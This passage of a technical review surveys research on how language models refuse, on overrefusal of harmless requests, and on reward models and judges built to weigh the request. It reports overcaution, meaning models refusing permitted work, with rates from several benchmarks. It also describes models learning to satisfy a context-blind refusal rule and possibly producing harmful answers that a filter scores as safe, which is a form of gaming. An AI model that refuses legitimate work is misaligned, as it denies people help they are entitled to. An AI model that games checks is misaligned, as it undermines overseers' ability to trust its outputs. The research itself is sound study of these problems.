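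Strengthening any of these patterns nevertheless had much the same effect. The researchers tested each pattern on 100 requests that the model should refuse and 100 that it should answer. Without intervention, each model refused half of each group. At the strength they chose for Gemma 2 9B, each of the 11 patterns made the model refuse at least 92% of the requests it should refuse and at least 93% of those it should answer. The choice of pattern mostly changed how the model refused. For example, one made it emphasise that it wasn't human, while another made it say that it didn't understand.

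The patterns seem to share a common core. Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity into simpler features, and found that some features recurred across many kinds of refusal while others were specific to one style or subject. At these intervention strengths the models refused nearly everything, which leaves little room for differences, so the similarity in behaviour is less striking than it first appears. But weaker interventions also increased both correct refusals and overrefusal.

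Amplifying this shared core therefore makes the model refuse more often without helping it decide which requests to refuse. A training signal that mainly strengthened the core would have the same drawback, though Joad and colleagues didn't test how training signals affect it.

Recognising harm may be partly separate from refusing. Joad and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yeo and colleagues, which found separate sets of features for harmfulness and refusal, and a 2026 study by Zhang and Sun, which separated detecting harm from carrying out a refusal. If so, a model could represent a request as harmless and refuse it anyway. Chen and colleagues' results also suggest this separation. In Llama 2 7B, harmful and borderline requests looked distinct in the middle layers but overlapped more in later ones, as if the model lost a distinction it had already made. However, their evidence is a two-dimensional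 plot, which can make groups seem to overlap when they are separate in other dimensions.

The opposite failure, answering harmful requests, can also arise inside the model. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found attention heads that suppress refusal in reasoning models. Switching off just 3% of those heads brought the rate of harmful outputs below 10%. So some harmful answers may come from a model that starts toward a refusal and doesn't complete it, rather than from one that learned from a judge that the answer was acceptable.

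Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, asked whether correct refusals and overrefusal depend on the same parameters. They copied parts of a safety-trained model into a matching model without that training, using harmful requests that only the safety-trained model had refused. In one pair of models, copying the feed-forward layers restored refusal of 19 of 30 harmful requests from one test set, but also made the model refuse 11 of 30 harmless ones. Copying the attention layers restored only 5 of the correct refusals and caused no overrefusal.

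In that pair, the model's ability to refuse harmful requests seems to have been stored largely with its tendency to refuse harmless ones. In the second pair, copying the feed-forward layers restored 21 of 30 correct refusals and caused no overrefusal, but that test included only five harmless requests. Copying selected blocks of layers sometimes produced more correct refusals or fewer incorrect ones than copying all the feed-forward layers. The two behaviours are therefore at least partly separable, even in a model where they initially seemed inseparable.

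## Reward signals built to weigh the request

If correct refusals and overrefusal are partly separable, a better training signal should be able to reduce overrefusal without increasing harmful answers, or the reverse. Researchers have tried to build such signals by accounting for the request in the preference data, the judge's input, the judge's training, or the formula that turns the judge's scores into a reward. Most report gains, but few give separate rates of overrefusal and harmful answers before and after using the new signal.

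### Preference pairs that penalise both errors

A judge trained only on dangerous requests can learn to prefer every refusal. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report on the open language model of that name, describes preference data designed to prevent this. NVIDIA started with requests already labelled harmful or safe. For harmful requests, the data ranked a safe reply above an unsafe one, and for safe requests, it ranked an ordinary answer above a refusal written from a template. NVIDIA drew candidate responses from five open models, filtered out those that didn't fit their role as preferred or rejected, and picked one pair per request at random.

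The judge trained on these pairs is itself a large language model. It reads the conversation and two candidate responses, reasons about them, and gives each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and the pair a ranking from 1 to 6. Its own training reward was

R = −10 · I − |P₁ − G₁| − |P₂ − G₂| − |P_r − G_r|

P₁ and P₂ are the judge's two scores, P_r is its ranking, the G terms are the correct values, and I is 1 if the output breaks the required format. Unlike the Bradley–Terry loss, this formula penalises a wrong score even when the two responses are ranked correctly, which should put scores for different requests on roughly the same scale.

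The pairs rule out a blanket preference for refusals, but they don't require the judge to use the request. A judge that scored harmless answers 3, refusals 2 and harmful answers 1 would get every safety pair right without it. Such a judge would still be useful for recognising harm in the content of a response, but it would fail on replies like "I think so", which can't be judged without the request.

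NVIDIA tracked the judge on two public benchmarks and an internal test set, and it improved steadily on all three. Those scores don't show how much the safety pairs changed the rate of overrefusal or missed harms, or how much they shaped the final model's behaviour.

### Reading a written policy with the case

A judge can weigh the request carefully and still apply the wrong rules. A bloody scene may suit a film studio's writing assistant but not an app for language learners. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that reads a written safety policy, the conversation and the response. It returns a label and a score between 0 and 1, which developers can use as a training reward.

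It is difficult to get the judge to use the policy instead of relying on what harmful text usually looks like. The researchers took real conversations from BeaverTails and WildGuardMix and had a language model write two new rules for each, one that the response would break and one that would permit it. They built new policies by dropping some of the original rules and adding one or both of the new ones. The correct label was unsafe if the response broke any rule in the policy. The same request and response could therefore be safe in one example and unsafe in another, so the judge couldn't determine the label from the conversation alone.

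They also wrote stricter and more lenient versions of the same rule. For violence, a strict version might forbid ten kinds of content and a lenient one only the worst three. The judge learned to give the same response a higher safety score under the lenient version. Language models don't always write rules as strict as intended, so the researchers tested each pair with a classifier and kept it only if they could be statistically confident that the strict version caught more than 95% of what the lenient version caught. They checked 100 of the surviving pairs by hand and found 85 in the intended order.

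The judge scored an F1 of 0.946 on CoSApien, a test with policies for particular businesses and settings. Llama Guard 3 8B scored 0.840. The judge scored only 0.815 when trained without the examples built from new rules, which is good evidence that those examples taught it to follow unfamiliar policies.

The judge still doesn't follow the policy completely. It flagged 84.3% of BeaverTails responses that broke a single rule when the policy contained that rule. Deleting the rule lowered the rate by only 12.5 percentage points, while replacing it with explicit permission lowered it by 70.8 points. The judge seems to apply its own standard of harm to anything the policy doesn't cover, so an operator who wants to allow something would have to permit it explicitly.

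To test for overrefusal, Jiang and colleagues used XSTest and OR-Bench, which contain requests but no responses. For each request, they created a mock response that agreed to the request and repeated it, then checked whether the judge flagged that response.

| Judge | F1 on XSTest | F1 on OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues' judge | 0.941 | 0.831 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.918 | 0.469 |
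| Llama 3.1 8B with instructions | 0.905 | 0.630 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.836 | 0.784 |

A low F1 score could come from false alarms, missed harms or both. The mock responses also contain no information beyond the request, so this tests how well the judge interprets requests.

The researchers then used the judge to train Mistral 7B for five settings whose policies it had not seen. The reward was the safety score multiplied by a helpfulness score from another model. With one of their two training methods, Mistral 7B scored higher on safety and helpfulness in all five settings than it did with Llama Guard 3 as the judge. In film production, for example, safety was 0.810 instead of 0.778, and helpfulness was 4.93 instead of 4.28. However, the figures for Llama Guard 3 are identical in two settings, which may be a copying error.

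The new judge produced more helpful and safer models than a guard with fixed rules did. Compared with Llama 3.1 8B, a more cautious judge given written instructions, it produced more helpful models in all five settings, but less safe ones. These figures don't measure overrefusal directly, because lower helpfulness can reflect poor answers as well as refusals.

### A judge that reasons from the policy

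OpenAI's two gpt-oss-safeguard models, released in October 2025, judge a text by writing out their reasoning about a supplied policy before labeling it. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which each model received several policies at once and had to give the correct label under every policy. The larger model did so for 46.3% of texts and the smaller one for 43.6%. The general-purpose models they were built from scored about 32%, and OpenAI's much larger GPT-5, with reasoning, scored 43.2%. An internal OpenAI judge scored 52.2%.

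The figures are low partly because one wrong label out of several counts as a failure. They also don't show the direction of the mistakes, so a model that flagged too much could get the same result as one that flagged too little.

OpenAI gives two limitations of gpt-oss-safeguard. Classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still do better, especially on complex risks. The models are also slow and expensive, which makes it hard to run them on all of a platform's content. For its own internal judge, OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to select which texts to examine, and sometimes runs the judge in the background so that users don't have to wait. If the small classifier is context-blind, though, a harmful text in mild language may never reach the judge that would have detected the harm.

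Cost matters even more in training, where a judge may have to score many responses to every request. Jiang and colleagues add that reasoning judges often give poorly calibrated scores. If a judge is well calibrated, about 70% of the responses it scores at 0.7 are safe. On CoSApien, the calibration error was 0.177 for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and 0.076 for their own judge. A filter with a good threshold may work well even with poorly calibrated scores, but a policy model in training needs scores that distinguish slightly better responses from slightly worse ones.

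### Recovering the request from the answer

The methods so far give a judge better examples or more to read. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead changed the training loss to discourage shortcuts that ignore the request. Their idea is that a response that addresses a request should contain enough information to recover the request's topic, which politeness and length don't help reveal.

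They collected 20,000 requests with four responses each, mostly from different language models. The four responses vary in style but share a purpose, so whatever they have in common should reflect the request. The researchers converted each response into a list of numbers, u, using a sparse autoencoder, and trained a simple linear decoder to predict a similar numerical representation of the request, x. The error of that prediction is

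s = ‖Lu + b − x‖²

The decoder learns L and b, and a lower s means the response fits the request better. When the decoder compared human-preferred responses with longer or more flattering rewrites, it gave the original the lower error in 87.7% of cases.

The reward model's loss for each pair then becomes

−log σ((r_c − r_r) + k(s_c − s_r))

Here r_c and r_r are the reward model's scores for the chosen and rejected responses, s_c and s_r are the decoder's errors, and k sets the strength of the adjustment. Suppose the chosen response already scores 1 point higher. In ordinary training, the push to widen that gap is 1 − σ(1) = 0.27. If the chosen response fits the request better and the adjustment is −1, the push rises to 0.50. If it fits worse and the adjustment is +1, the push falls to 0.12. The reward model learns most from pairs in which people preferred the more relevant response. Mao and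 colleagues' method has a similar aim but postpones training on pairs that the reward model can already tell apart without seeing the request.

This approach creates a safety problem because a refusal such as "I can't help with that" barely relates to the specific request, while a harmful answer addresses it directly. The adjustment would therefore weaken the training signal that teaches a judge to prefer refusals of dangerous requests. Lu and colleagues switch the adjustment off when the chosen response fits the request much worse than the rejected one, which affected about 7% of training pairs.

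That didn't fully solve the problem. On RewardBench, overall accuracy rose, but safety accuracy fell:

| Reward model | Overall, ordinary training | Overall, new loss | Safety, ordinary training | Safety, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 72.46% | 74.54% | 83.24% | 79.05% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 83.22% | 86.83% | 89.73% | 88.24% |

The published settings suggest one reason. With k at 64,000, a difference of 0.001 between the two errors changes the gap by 64 points, which would almost stop the judge from learning from a pair whose chosen response fits worse. The cut-off is 0.005, so many refusals could fall below it and have little influence on training. This assumes the published values use the same scale as the formula.

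As with Mao and colleagues' results, RewardBench's safety score doesn't show which of the two errors increased. Still, the result is a reason not to treat relevance as a substitute for judging harm. The decoder itself was near chance at telling chosen from rejected responses, and on safety pairs it picked the chosen one only 46% of the time.

### Changing the rules with the request

Developers can also keep the same judge and make the reward formula depend on the kind of request. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, developed an early version at OpenAI because they wanted more control than human preferences gave them. In one of their experiments, some annotators ranking replies about self-harm favoured those that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not help users in other countries.

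Their method sorts each request into a category, and the category determines whether the model should comply, refuse briefly or decline with more care, as in a conversation about self-harm. A language model then estimates the probability that simple statements about the response are true, such as that it refuses, contains judgmental language or gives a complete answer. The total reward is

R_total = R_helpful + Σᵢ wᵢ φᵢ

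R_helpful comes from an ordinary reward model trained only on helpfulness. Each φᵢ is one of the estimated probabilities, or a combination of them, and each wᵢ is a weight fitted so that better responses rank higher. The rules for combining the probabilities depend on the request's category, so the same polite refusal can gain reward as the ideal response when the request calls for one, or lose reward as an unacceptable response when the model should answer.

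Breaking the judgment into simple questions works only if the judge can answer them correctly. On a set of responses that the researchers labelled, the smallest judge was right 43.78% of the time and the largest 93.63%.

Mu and colleagues combined safety and usefulness into one score. Their method scored 97.1, compared with 91.7 for training on human feedback. They report that safety was similar for both and that most of the difference came from fewer needless refusals. But a model trained only to be helpful scored 95.8, so safety training had little room to improve the combined score.

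### A minimum rule for benign requests

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, use a simpler formula. A reward model gives each response separate scores for safety, usefulness and honesty. For a request labelled harmful, the reward is the safety score. For a request labelled benign, it is

min(safety, average of the three scores)

A response in the wrong format gets zero in either case. Taking the minimum caps a very safe but useless response at its average, and a useful but unsafe response at its safety score.

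Take a user who asks how to kill a Python program, with these invented scores:

| Response | Safety | Usefulness | Honesty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains how to stop the program | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Refuses | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.63 |

A safety-only reward scores the answer 0.80 and the refusal 0.99, so training favours the refusal. The minimum rule lowers the refusal's score to 0.63 and leaves the answer's at 0.80, so training favours the answer.

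Suppose instead that the judge gives more weight to the word "kill" and scores the answer's safety at 0.50. The answer's average is then 0.80, so its reward is 0.50, and the refusal again gets the higher reward. The minimum rule makes usefulness count toward the reward, but it doesn't correct a judge that badly misreads the request.

The formula is part of a larger method called Beacon, which also addresses a problem that remains even if the judge is always right. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, samples several responses to a request and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If a model answers a harmful request safely only 5% of the time, the chance that all eight responses in a group are unsafe is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. All eight then get the same low safety reward, so none is above average and the model learns nothing from the comparison. Beacon therefore trains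 the model directly on safe example answers. On benign requests, it penalises movement away from the model's original behaviour.

These are the rates of harmful responses on two tests and of refusals on the harmless part of XSTest:

| Model | Training | HarmBench, harmful | WildJailbreak, harmful | XSTest, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 35.05% | 38.35% | 0.40% |
| Qwen3-8B | Ordinary GRPO | 27.74% | 30.10% | 2.00% |
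| Qwen3-8B | Beacon | 3.99% | 2.00% | 1.20% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | None | 52.33% | 49.70% | 0.40% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | Ordinary GRPO | 18.77% | 12.40% | 25.60% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | Beacon | 20.93% | 3.10% | 0.40% |

The DeepSeek results are more striking because ordinary GRPO made that model refuse a quarter of the harmless questions, and Beacon avoided this entirely. Beacon also reduced harmful responses on WildJailbreak more than GRPO did, though not on HarmBench.

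Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B without parts of the method. Refusals on XSTest rose from 1.20% to 7.80% without the category-dependent reward, to 6.60% without the penalty on benign requests, and to 14.40% without either. So the category-dependent reward helped, but it needed the penalty to bring overrefusal down to about 1%. The effect on harmful answers is harder to judge because the safety averages in the main results include XSTest, while those in this comparison can't. One of them is lower than its XSTest refusals alone would allow.

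XSTest is also fairly easy for these models, which refused almost none of its questions before training. A harder test such as OR-Bench might show more overrefusal.

### Rewarding the reasoning as well as the answer

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, which gives developers another place to apply a reward. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, use it to make a model conclude explicitly that a benign request is benign. For each request in a benign dataset, the reward is

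R = R_reasoning + γ₁ R_consistency + γ₂ R_usefulness

For harmless requests, R_reasoning is high if the model's reasoning identifies the request as harmless, R_consistency is high if the final answer follows from that conclusion, and R_usefulness is high if the answer is correct and helpful. GPT-4o assigns the scores using guidelines that another language model wrote for each request. For harmful requests, similar rewards favour recognising the danger, keeping harmful content out of both the reasoning and the answer, and offering constructive advice.

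| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.67% | 51.68% |
| Trained without benign requests | 47.67% | 98.99% |
| Trained with benign requests | 22.33% | 96.05% |

Adding the benign requests and their rewards halved overrefusal, but unsafe responses rose from about 1% to about 4%. The final model was still nearly five times as likely as the original model to refuse a harmless request. These refusal figures are averages over three tests, and the safety figures are averages over two. One of the refusal tests comes from FalseReject, which also supplied the benign training requests, but refusals also fell on the other two, from 42% to 10% on XSTest and from 36% to 18% on OKTest.

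Sun and colleagues introduced the benign data and the new rewards at the same time, so some of the improvement might have come from training on benign requests with any sensible reward. Xue and colleagues, for example, reduced overrefusal using trigger-matched data without a judge.

Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, argue that a model that avoids every dangerous interpretation can't tell whether an ambiguous request is dangerous, so it refuses. On harmful requests, their method rewards the model for considering a harmful reading in its reasoning and, separately, for giving a safe final answer. On harmless requests, it rewards helpfulness.

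Harmful reasoning earns a limited reward:

min(harm(reasoning), 0.3)

The reward for the final answer is 1 − harm(answer), where the harm scores come from OpenAI's moderation service. Kim and Kumar first added the two rewards and applied the sum to the whole output. The model learned to give safe answers quickly, but its reasoning kept getting more harmful, even on harmless requests, and its answers to those requests became less helpful. The method worked better when they applied each reward only to its own part of the output.

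The resulting 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 0.930 on a measure that combines resistance to attacks with willingness to answer harmless requests. Rewarding only the final answer gave 0.892. The measure is a quadratic mean of the two scores, √((a² + b²)/2), which slightly favours unbalanced results. A model with 100% on one and 80% on the other would score 0.906, while one with 90% on both would score 0.900. The improvement is encouraging, but the combined score doesn't show how much the model improved at resisting attacks or at answering harmless requests.

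It is hard to say which treatment of harmful reasoning is better. When Sun and colleagues removed the reward for keeping harmful content out of the reasoning and the answer, the rate of safe responses on WildJailbreak fell from 98.40% to 66.40%. But this also removed the pressure on the final answer, which Kim and Kumar kept. Reasoning through harmful readings also creates a new risk if users can see the reasoning.

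Kim and Kumar's formula for the safety score uses the final answer but not the request. The request affects the reward only through its label, which determines whether the model is rewarded for safety or helpfulness.

### The label that comes first

Nemotron's preference pairs, Beacon, SAVeR² and competing rewards all require each training request to be labeled harmful or benign in advance. Rule Based Rewards require a more detailed category. A correct label can make up for a judge that weighs the request poorly, but the reward can train the wrong behavior if the label is wrong, however good the judge is.

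In the Python example, labelling the question harmful would switch Beacon's reward back to safety alone, and the refusal would score higher, 0.99 to 0.80. If a developer mislabelled 5% of 1,000 benign requests, training could favour refusal on 50 of them, probably the ones that sound most dangerous, where overrefusal is already most common. Nemotron's filters offer some protection, because a harmless request wrongly labelled harmful may never produce the unsafe response needed to complete the pair.

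Such mistakes are probably common in existing data, given how poorly the request labels in Mishra and colleagues' collection predicted harmful answers. Shared request labels like Lyu and Rahmani's are consistent but can still be wrong.

Moving the problem to the label can still make it easier to solve, because each training request needs a label only once and the number of requests can be small. Mu and colleagues used about 6,700 conversations, and the smaller SAVeR² models needed only 1,000 to 3,000 training examples. A developer could have several people check that many requests, but not every message in a deployed service.

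Neither Lu and colleagues' loss nor a judge that reads a policy needs a separate label for each request. Jiang and colleagues' reward doesn't need one either, because it multiplies safety by helpfulness for every request. With the invented scores above, and usefulness used as the measure of helpfulness, the answer about Python would get 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76 and the refusal 0.99 × 0.10 = 0.10. The answer would still score higher than the refusal if its safety score fell to 0.50.

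The same formula is riskier when the request is dangerous. A harmful answer with a usefulness of 0.95 would beat the refusal if its safety score exceeded about 0.10, so a judge that was only slightly too lenient could reward harm. With a correct label, Beacon would reward the refusal unless the judge scored the harmful answer's safety above 0.99. Using a label therefore protects against harms the judge misses, but gives up the protection that multiplication offers against wrong labels.

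Some requests can't be correctly labeled harmful or benign, such as one that a vaccine researcher and an attacker could both send. A useful reply might explain the general science but leave out the dangerous details. If the request is labeled harmful, a refusal earns at least as much reward as that partial answer. Labeling it benign leaves the safety score as the only protection against a reply that includes those details.

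## Judging the content of the answer, and how far to trust stated purposes

When an honest user and an attacker could send the same request, a judge can consider what the answer would enable someone to do instead of guessing at the user's intent. OpenAI adopted this approach for GPT-5 in August 2025 and calls it safe completion.

### Why a yes-or-no decision is brittle

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that OpenAI had trained earlier ChatGPT models to either answer a request fully or refuse it outright, depending on whether they judged it acceptable. They show the weakness of this approach with two requests to o3, which was trained this way. Both asked for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic material from a distance. o3 fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one that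 sounded slightly more suspicious.

If the details were dangerous, the first answer was a missed harm, and if they were acceptable, the refusal was an overrefusal. So o3 made at least one mistake, unless a small difference in phrasing reveals a lot about the user, which seems doubtful.

### Rewarding answers that are both safe and useful

Safe-completion training starts with examples of three kinds of response: a full answer, general guidance without operational detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses two reward models, which both receive the request and the final answer. One gives a safety score s, from 0 for a severe violation of OpenAI's content policy to 1 for none. The other gives a helpfulness score h, also between 0 and 1. The reward is

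r = h · s

Jiang and colleagues' reward has the same form, but here h can be high either because the answer does what the user asked or because it explains a refusal well and offers something useful instead.

These invented scores are for a request with both good and bad uses:

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer with dangerous details | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
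| Bare refusal | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| General explanation without the details | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.62 |

The general explanation wins easily.

Giving credit for indirect help also protects against a lenient safety judge. Suppose a refusal with good alternatives scores 0.60 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. A harmful answer that scores 0.95 for helpfulness would need a safety score above 0.63 to beat it, but only about 0.1 to beat a bare refusal.

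But the same credit can encourage overrefusal. If a judge misreads the question about killing a Python program and scores the correct answer's safety at 0.50, that answer earns 0.48, while a refusal with alternatives earns 0.60. To prevent this, the helpfulness model would have to score the refusal lower because this user didn't need an alternative. Safe completion therefore still depends on judges that take the request into account, though not on guessing the user's motive.

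OpenAI also changed its policy on illegal activity. The model now judges whether its response would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act, rather than whether the request seeks instructions for wrongdoing. For example, it may describe well-known car theft methods in broad terms, but not give a usable procedure. Stated intent still counts. If a user says they plan to hurt people, the model should refuse to give even general information that it would otherwise provide.

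### What OpenAI measured

Yuan and colleagues made two comparisons. The controlled one used two models similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that were meant to differ only in their safety training. The other compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differed in many other ways. The researchers took about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT and sampled four answers to each request from every model. A reasoning model graded the answers and classed each request as benign, malicious or dual-use, meaning that the user's intent was unclear.

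In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use requests safer. Safety stayed about the same for the other two groups, apart from a small decline on malicious requests about illegal activity. GPT-5 Thinking's safety rate was 9 percentage points higher than o3's on dual-use requests and 10 points higher on malicious ones.

In the controlled comparison, helpfulness, measured only on safe answers, rose by more than 1 point on a 4-point scale for malicious requests. This is partly because a bare refusal scores 1 and a refusal that teaches the user about safety scores 2. The gains on benign and dual-use requests were small. Those gains are more relevant to overrefusal, but an average helpfulness score doesn't show how often the models refused.

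People also compared the models' answers to 2,000 requests about illegal activity, without seeing OpenAI's policy:

| | Controlled pair, refusal training | Controlled pair, safe completion | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Judged more helpful than the other model's answer | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

The newer models' failures tended to be less serious. On 620 requests related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Such a share can fall just because a model makes more minor mistakes, but on the main set of requests, severity was also lower when the researchers counted all answers, not only the unsafe ones.

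The controlled comparison is good evidence that a model can become more useful without becoming less safe. But it tested the reward and the new example answers together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed to the improvement.

### Safe completion in later models

OpenAI has kept the approach. In December 2025, its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* described the safety measures for GPT-5.2 as largely the same as those for GPT-5. The main safety metric in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) is the safe completion rate, the share of cases in which the model's response and actions stay within policy. The *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (October 2026), on GPT-6.1 Terra, still has a section on safe completions.

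OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra both handled harmful requests more safely and was more helpful on legitimate ones than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. In biology, the results were more mixed:

| Biology requests | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Severe risk, safe response | 0.943 | 0.998 |
| Dual-use, safe response | 0.911 | 0.970 |
| Benign, not overrefused | 0.989 | 0.978 |

These scores imply that unsafe responses to dual-use requests fell by about two thirds, while overrefusal doubled from 1.1% to 2.2%. SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, found a similar trade-off with OpenAI's safeguards in place. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but allowed 95.3% of benign ones, down from 99%. Astra also had new training against attacks, so safe completion may not have caused either change, but judging the content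 of answers hasn't removed the trade-off.

Some harm also isn't visible in any single answer. OpenAI tested Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence where the danger is clear only from the whole exchange, and it has a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. In its analysis of cyberattacks, OpenAI also considers users who build a harmful plan from steps that are each permissible. A judge that looked at one answer at a time could approve every step.

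A model's trained caution can also weaken between versions. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version that, with its biological filters switched off, rarely refused requests in one biology benchmark. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout.

### Staying away from the filter's threshold

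Developers can also train a model to suit the filter it will run behind. The standard method in *Don't Walk the Line*, which first appeared in October 2025, is called Boundary Guidance. Let t be the filter's estimate of the probability that an answer is unsafe, and suppose the filter blocks answers at 0.5 or above. The reward is

R = u + |t − 0.5|

Here, u is a usefulness score from a separate reward model. The second term is zero at the threshold and grows as the answer becomes more clearly safe or more clearly unsafe. An unsafe answer can receive this bonus because the filter should then block it.

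As t rises, the value of showing the answer falls or stays the same, and the value of blocking it rises or stays the same. The two values are equal at the best threshold. Moving t away from that threshold in either direction makes one option at least as good as it was there. The system therefore does worst at the threshold, which is the reason to avoid it.

The researchers trained four models on 7,880 requests, about half of them attempts to get around safety training. GPT-4.1 then graded each model together with its filter, with blocked answers counted as harmless but unhelpful:

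| Model | Helpfulness, before | Helpfulness, after | Harmfulness, before | Harmfulness, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 2.13 | 2.26 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.72 | 2.75 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.63 | 2.66 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.77 | 2.71 | 0.14 | 0.03 |

Harmfulness fell in every model after training with Boundary Guidance, and helpfulness changed little except in the smallest model. But these results compare each model only with itself before the training, so they don't show that Boundary Guidance beats the usual method of training a model to avoid being blocked, which it was meant to improve on. Each result also comes from a single training run.

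Boundary Guidance can inherit the filter's blindness to context, because the bonus depends on how confident the filter is, not on whether it is right. A harmful answer in mild language that gets a t of 0.05 from the filter gets a bonus of 0.45, the same as a harmless answer with that score. A harmless answer full of alarming words might get a t of 0.95, in which case it would also get a bonus of 0.45, but the filter would then block it.

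The argument about the threshold doesn't rule this out, because it holds only if all answers with the same score are equally worth blocking. Even if that is roughly true before training, the model could learn to produce more of the harmful answers that the filter scores as safe. *Don't Walk the Line* acknowledges this risk. GPT-4.1's grades suggest that it wasn't a large problem in these experiments, but GPT-4.1 could miss some of the same harmful answers as the filter.

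Boundary Guidance may also conflict with safe completion. A general answer to a dual-use request seems likely to get a middling score from a filter, and the bonus would push the model away from such answers.

### Why a stated purpose may deserve little weight

Anyone can claim to be a nurse, a novelist or a security researcher, and a judge usually can't check. Pandit and colleagues disregard such claims entirely in their labels. Most people who say they are nurses probably are, but a claim can become less informative once a judge starts to rely on it.

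Suppose 1,000 people send a sensitive request and 10 of them are malicious. Of the 990 honest users, 300 say they are nurses, as does one malicious user. Only 1 in 301 people making the claim is malicious, compared with 9 in 699 of the rest, so the claim is reassuring. If the judge starts answering only self-described nurses, all 10 malicious users may say the same. If they do, 10 of the 310 people making the claim are malicious, and the claim becomes a slight warning sign. The judge also turns away 690 honest users who didn't mention a profession.

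### Keeping behaviour the same when the wording changes

A user can also reword a harmful request without changing its aim. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, train a model to behave consistently across such rewordings. They use "context" to mean the surface form of a request, such as its wording, format or a surrounding story. This is narrower than the context a judge might need to assess harm.

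They prepare several versions of each task. Some, called anchors, have a fixed format such as multiple choice, so a program can check the answer. The others are open-ended and need a language model as a judge, which is less reliable. A simple way to encourage consistency is to penalise differences in performance between versions, but a model can reduce those differences by getting worse at the anchors. The researchers' method, Anchor Invariance Regularization (AIR), instead adds the penalty

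Σ (R_c − τ)²

R_c is the average loss on open-ended version c, and τ is the average loss on the anchors. Training treats τ as a constant when calculating this penalty, so doing worse on the anchors can't reduce the penalty.

If the anchors average a reward of 0.9 and an open-ended version averages 0.5, AIR reinforces the open-ended answers that earned rewards. If the open-ended version averages 1.0 and the anchors only 0.6, AIR discourages those answers, on the assumption that the judge scored them too high.

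Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 14B on a mixture of safety, moral reasoning and mathematics. These are its safety results on versions that came from different models and procedures than the training data, with GPT-5.2 for comparison:

| Model and training | Versions handled correctly | Tasks with every version handled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, GRPO alone | 73.04% | 13.73% |
| Qwen2.5, GRPO with the simple penalty | 62.25% | 8.82% |
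| Qwen2.5, GRPO with AIR | 88.24% | 60.78% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85.05% | 26.47% |

The last column is a strict measure, since a model that was right 85% of the time, with independent errors, would get all of eight versions right in only 27% of cases. But although Qwen with AIR and GPT-5.2 handled similar shares of individual versions correctly, Qwen with AIR was still more than twice as likely to get every version of a task right. Across all three subjects, AIR raised this measure from 23.05% to 56.54%.

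In another experiment, the researchers deliberately replaced the judge for open-ended versions with a context-blind rule that gave full reward to any response containing a refusal phrase, such as an apology. With ordinary training, the model learned to satisfy the rule but did badly when a proper judge assessed its answers. With AIR, it also satisfied the rule but did much better with the proper judge. A small amount of reliable feedback can therefore limit the damage from a judge that looks only for refusal cues.

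The safety tasks came from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, so these scores don't show whether AIR increases overrefusal. A model could become more consistent by treating every request that resembles an attack as harmful. The researchers also found that too strong a penalty reduced accuracy, and they suggest it may suppress legitimate differences between versions. Testing AIR on matched pairs would show whether the model still responds differently when a small change makes a request harmless.

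### Which context should change the verdict

Wang and colleagues want behaviour to stay the same across contexts, while much of the evidence on safety judges suggests that they should take more context into account. These aims are compatible if a judge distinguishes context that changes the likely harm from framing that doesn't. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a user says that a factory is poisoning the town's water and asks for a fake official website to alarm people into action. The motive is sympathetic, but it doesn't make the fake website any less deceptive. The trained model declined to make the website and suggested collecting evidence and contacting journalists and lawyers.

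For claims that a judge can't check, it helps to ask what would happen if the claim were false. Let p be the probability that it is true, B the benefit of answering if it is true, and D the damage if it is false. Answering is worthwhile if

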